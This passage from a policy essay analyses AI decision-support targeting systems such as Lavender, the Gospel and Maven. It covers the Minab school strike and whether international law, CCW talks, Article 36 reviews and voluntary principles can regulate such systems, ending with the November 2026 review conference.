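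None of these figures can isolate the effect of AI. They cover deaths from every kind of attack, including artillery and strikes on targets that analysts had found without AI. The military also adopted Lavender widely at about the same time as it loosened its casualty limits and added junior militants to its target list, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the three changes. The civilian share is also a poor measure of the harm that AI most plausibly did, because doubling the number of strikes in the calculation above doubles the civilian deaths without changing the share.

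A proper comparison would need to match strikes that began with an AI recommendation to similar strikes that did not but had the same casualty limit and type of bomb. The military itself may not be able to make this comparison. According to +972 Magazine, it stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, so it may not know whom many of those strikes killed.

The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026, presents the accounts of 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is many more than the six in the Lavender report, but Abraham co-directed the film, which also draws on earlier reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

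### The school in Minab and Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In a 2026 essay, Marijan wrote that outdated intelligence, "rather than AI itself", was likely responsible. Her account matched early reporting. The building had once belonged to a military base, and in March officials told the New York Times that human error was the likely cause.

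Later reporting attributes a larger role to AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, American media reports from September on the findings of an unreleased Pentagon investigation. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the school. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

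The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Those warnings appeared in the target-development platform. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the review also blamed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Its headline is misleading because the AI system was only one of several causes.

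These findings fit Marijan's argument better than her own summary of the case does. If the reports are right, some officers relied on the software for a check it was not making, the kind of misplaced trust she had warned about. But defenders of AI targeting can also cite the case, because a system that had connected the analyst's note to the target file might have saved the school. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

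Marijan's other case is Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, identified him in a joint investigation. Marijan describes him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. Officials have made no such acknowledgement about the strike on the Obeid family's building, and the role of AI there is a guess. Even in al-Rawi's case, the acknowledgement does not establish whether AI proposed the site of the strike, or whether an analyst working without it would have chosen the same one.

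## Why rules on autonomous weapons leave these systems out

The main international talks on AI in weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Even a strong agreement there on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the Gospel or Lavender. As Marijan pointed out in The Ploughshares Monitor in 2024, governments do not regard decision-support systems as weapons, so these tools fall outside the mandate of the CCW's expert group.

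### Where the Geneva talks draw the line

The expert group, which dates from 2016, deals with autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare these weapons with decision-support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They note that the group has mostly stayed neutral about technology, so a weapon does not need AI to count as autonomous. It counts if no person has to act between the machine's choice of a target and the use of force. Landmines can therefore qualify, and some specialists classify them as autonomous weapons. Lavender does not qualify, however strongly its score influenced the officer who approved the strike.

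The American Patriot missile system can fall on either side of this line, depending on its mode. An operator has to order the launch in manual mode, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policymakers consider how people use a system as well as how it is built. They also warn that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if operators passively approve whatever it recommends.

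States could bring Lavender into the existing talks by defining an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without meaningful human control, and treating a 20-second check as no control at all. But the rule would be hard to apply. Whether it covered the software would depend on how officers behaved on a given day, which outsiders cannot observe, and a government could always cite the person who approved the target as evidence of human control. The Israeli tools also do not fire weapons. The argument would work better for some experimental systems that Blanchard and Bruun describe, in which the AI is linked directly to fire control and can cue a weapon automatically.

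### Is the Gospel a "means of warfare"?

Marijan's 2024 article considers another way to bring these systems under the rules. It relies on the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), by Tal Mimran, Gal Dahan, Magda Pacholska and Lena Trabucco. Mimran and Dahan also defended Israel's review process. *Beyond the Headlines* classes the Gospel as a "means of warfare", a legal category broader than "weapon" that includes equipment and systems that facilitate military operations, such as a surveillance system that can collect information about targets. Marijan infers that the Gospel and similar tools come under the CCW, because the CCW is part of international humanitarian law, and that the talks could "in theory" expand to include them.

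This doesn't follow, because humanitarian law regulates all means of warfare and the CCW is only one part of that law. The same reasoning would bring reconnaissance satellites under the CCW. Each of the treaty's five existing protocols deals with a specific kind of weapon, and its amendment clause provides for new protocols on other categories of conventional weapons. Mimran and his co-authors reach the opposite conclusion from Marijan's. Of the Israeli systems they discuss, they count only the missile defences Iron Dome and David's Sling as autonomous weapons. They write that the others "are simply not weapons" and so fall outside the expert group's purview.

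Marijan more modestly suggests that states could at least share views in Geneva on decision-support systems and how they relate to growing autonomy in weapons. States can do this if every member agrees, however the Gospel is legally classified, but its classification does not oblige them to.

The label's main effect is to support a legal review. Before a state uses a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit that use in some or all circumstances. The Lieber Institute article recommends such a review for the Gospel, covering human rights law as well as the law of war.

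Israel is not a party to the Protocol, however, and the four authors doubt that Article 36 has become customary law. They also cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the right to life as calling for similar reviews. But that interpretation is not binding, and Israel is hesitant to apply human rights law in armed conflict.

Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far Article 36 applies to decision-support systems, even for states that have joined Additional Protocol I. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that software built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare and that software influencing how a military uses its weapons is a "method". Article 36 covers both, so on the ICRC's view the Gospel would need a review even if Mimran and his colleagues had chosen the wrong label.

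Such a review of Lavender could have let lawyers and engineers ask, before the first strike, who was in the training data, what the error rate was and who would set the threshold. Extending the system to thousands of junior operatives would arguably have required another review, since it changed how the military used its weapons. But Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state, so the military would have been reviewing itself, with no duty to publish the result.

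### Widen the talks or keep the subjects apart?

Blanchard and Bruun consider whether states should add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a dedicated process for them, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political will, but they recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed.

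The case for widening the talks is mostly practical. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing how people interact with automated targeting, how much a commander must be able to foresee, and how to keep someone accountable when many people contributed to a result. All of this is relevant to Lavender. Starting again elsewhere would take time and money, and it could produce inconsistent rules for overlapping systems. For example, a Patriot battery could come under different rules whenever its operator changed the mode.

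But the two kinds of system need different safeguards. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it, and circumstances may then change. States can reduce this risk by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, or by requiring a way to stop the weapon. A way to stop the weapon would have made little difference with Lavender, because no attack followed until an officer approved a name. For a decision-support system, the important questions are whether the officer can challenge or correct a recommendation and how far the law allows the officer to rely on it. Blanchard and Bruun say the debate on autonomous weapons has not dealt much with the second question.

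Decision-support systems are also a much broader subject than autonomous weapons, because armies use them for supply, maintenance and forecasting as well as targeting. Covering all these uses could make the Geneva talks too superficial to be useful, while covering only the systems most like autonomous weapons would leave out most of the subject. Limiting the talks to targeting would help, although even there the software can influence decisions long before an attack.

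Blanchard and Bruun also object to the group's neutrality about technology. Much of the worry about Lavender is about AI specifically and the personal data it uses. A forum that treats AI as incidental could miss what regulators have learned from AI in health care and policing, and neglect the human rights questions raised by mass surveillance. This is a good reason not to rely on the CCW alone, since the Israeli systems depended on years of surveillance of Palestinians.

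There is also a tactical reason for leaving these systems out. The CCW works by consensus, so adding a disputed subject gives opponents another reason to block an agreement. A state that might accept limits on fully autonomous weapons could refuse them if the same text also restricted the intelligence software it already uses.

A separate process would avoid some of these problems. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, and states held UN exchanges on the subject in June 2026. Talks on military AI as a whole can cover the Gospel without anyone first having to prove that it is a weapon. States could also set up a working group on decision-support systems within the CCW, though it would have the same consensus problem. States would need time to agree on the scope of any new process, and many governments lack the staff to follow another set of negotiations.

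### Existing law and voluntary principles

States could also rely on existing law, which applies whether or not software suggested the target. The duty to verify targets already covers the cursory checks that Abraham's sources described, but the law lacks a precise standard for how much an officer may rely on a probability.

Marijan does not think existing law is enough. She told Puddister that some of these systems could learn and that many are black boxes. She conceded that states violate humanitarian law "constantly" and that enforcing it is a challenge. But she considers the existing law better than nothing, partly because it gives weaker states a way to show how others have wronged them. She said that even powerful governments try to justify themselves, and cited the case the United States made for invading Iraq.

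The concession somewhat weakens the argument for new rules. If a government ignores the duty to verify targets, it may also ignore a duty to exercise meaningful control over software. A more specific rule could still help by making violations easier to identify. "Examine the underlying intelligence before approving a person as a target" leaves much less room for argument than "take feasible precautions."

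Unlike the CCW, voluntary principles cover decision-support systems, but states can ignore them. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024), by Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, describes the Political Declaration that the United States presented in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The declaration calls for auditable systems with well-defined uses, testing throughout their life, and senior review of high-consequence applications. Fifty-one states had endorsed it by January 2024. Israel attended the summit but had endorsed neither the declaration nor the summit's more modest communiqué.

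Shehabi and Lubin also question Washington's commitment to these norms, because it was giving Israel intelligence for targeting while saying little about the arrangement. Their criticism suggests that voluntary principles could be useful even without Israel's signature, since a supplier that has promised to require auditable systems could demand the same of a partner before sharing intelligence. But the declaration is not legally binding, so the supplier would have to be willing to apply pressure.

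### The November 2026 Review Conference

Marijan suggested working through the CCW but doubted it would succeed. In 2024 she wrote that members increasingly take consensus to mean unanimity and that, with opposition from states such as Russia, the convention "seems ill-suited" to deal with either autonomous weapons or decision-support systems. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, largely confirmed her doubts.

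Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and bases some of the account on what delegates said in the hallways.

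According to Løvold, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, marking them as disputed. Supporters then gave up one element after another. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. neither was in the draft. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

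ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the deadline. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that some negotiators thought the outcome was better than nothing because it showed the UN's disarmament process could still function. The mandate keeps a binding protocol possible, but any one of the convention's 128 parties can block it.

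The difference between "negotiate" and "elaborate" matters less for the Gospel and Lavender, because the original proposal concerned autonomous weapons. Even if its supporters had won everything they wanted, it would probably have left out decision-support systems. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, however, included "AI in the targeting cycle" in the technology that she said needs a treaty. Campaigners may therefore try to widen the subject before 2028, but they would need the agreement of the same states that would not accept the word "negotiate".

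Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, had discussed that possibility when Marijan interviewed her in 2025 for Project Ploughshares' *Q&A*. Nadibaidze thought a new binding instrument was unlikely unless a smaller group of supportive states adopted one, perhaps through the General Assembly. Judging from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, she thought even this could take years. In the short term, she expected non-binding principles, standards and best-practice guides. Marijan did not endorse these views in the interview.

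A treaty among supporters would avoid the veto, but it would not bind states that stayed out. If Israel, Russia and the United States did not join, the treaty would have little immediate effect on their targeting. It might still influence them indirectly, for example if members refused to export components or share data for systems that broke its rules.

### What Marijan and Project Ploughshares propose

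In its 2025 *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, Project Ploughshares names Lavender and the Gospel and says international discussions have not sufficiently addressed military decision-making. The institute asks states to develop norms, regulations and training requirements that would improve operators' understanding, counter automation bias and "ensure genuine human engagement". It also wants export controls and technology impact assessments for civilian technology with military uses, and more help for governments that lack the expertise to take part in negotiations.

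The submission calls for "concrete, enforceable frameworks" but specifies neither a treaty on decision-support systems nor a minimum standard of review. Training would do little where officers had orders to accept Lavender's list. The call for genuine engagement is more useful, but the term would need a definition clear enough to show when a military had failed to meet it.

Marijan went further in the July 2025 interview with Puddister, calling for an international agreement covering both autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems, with additional agreements to follow. She said the first could be "very broad" but had to be legally binding. Such an agreement would close the gap in the CCW talks without anyone having to decide whether a given tool is a weapon. It would also give militaries less reason to keep a token human approval to avoid the rules on autonomous weapons.

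A broad text is easier to agree on, but Israel could cite its published procedure and claim that it already complies. A treaty that only required human judgement would add little to that procedure, so most new restrictions would have to come from later, more detailed agreements.

By 2026, Marijan was focusing more on what governments can do without a treaty, because new agreements "remain politically difficult". Her proposals on training, transparency and documentation would let outsiders compare the rules with practice. She accepts that militaries must protect sensitive operational information, but wants them to explain how they evaluate their systems against their legal obligations.

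These measures fit decision-support systems better than most of what states have discussed in Geneva. They would apply to the Gospel whether it is a means of warfare, a method or neither, and a single government could adopt them immediately, though persuading it to do so would be difficult. Marijan told Puddister that participants in the international discussions had learned nothing about these technologies from Israel and had relied entirely on journalists. That slightly overstates the case, because the Israeli military had published a description of both systems in June 2024, but it included no error rates, review times or rejection rates. Marijan has not specified who would carry out the independent reviews or what would happen if a military refused to hand over its records.
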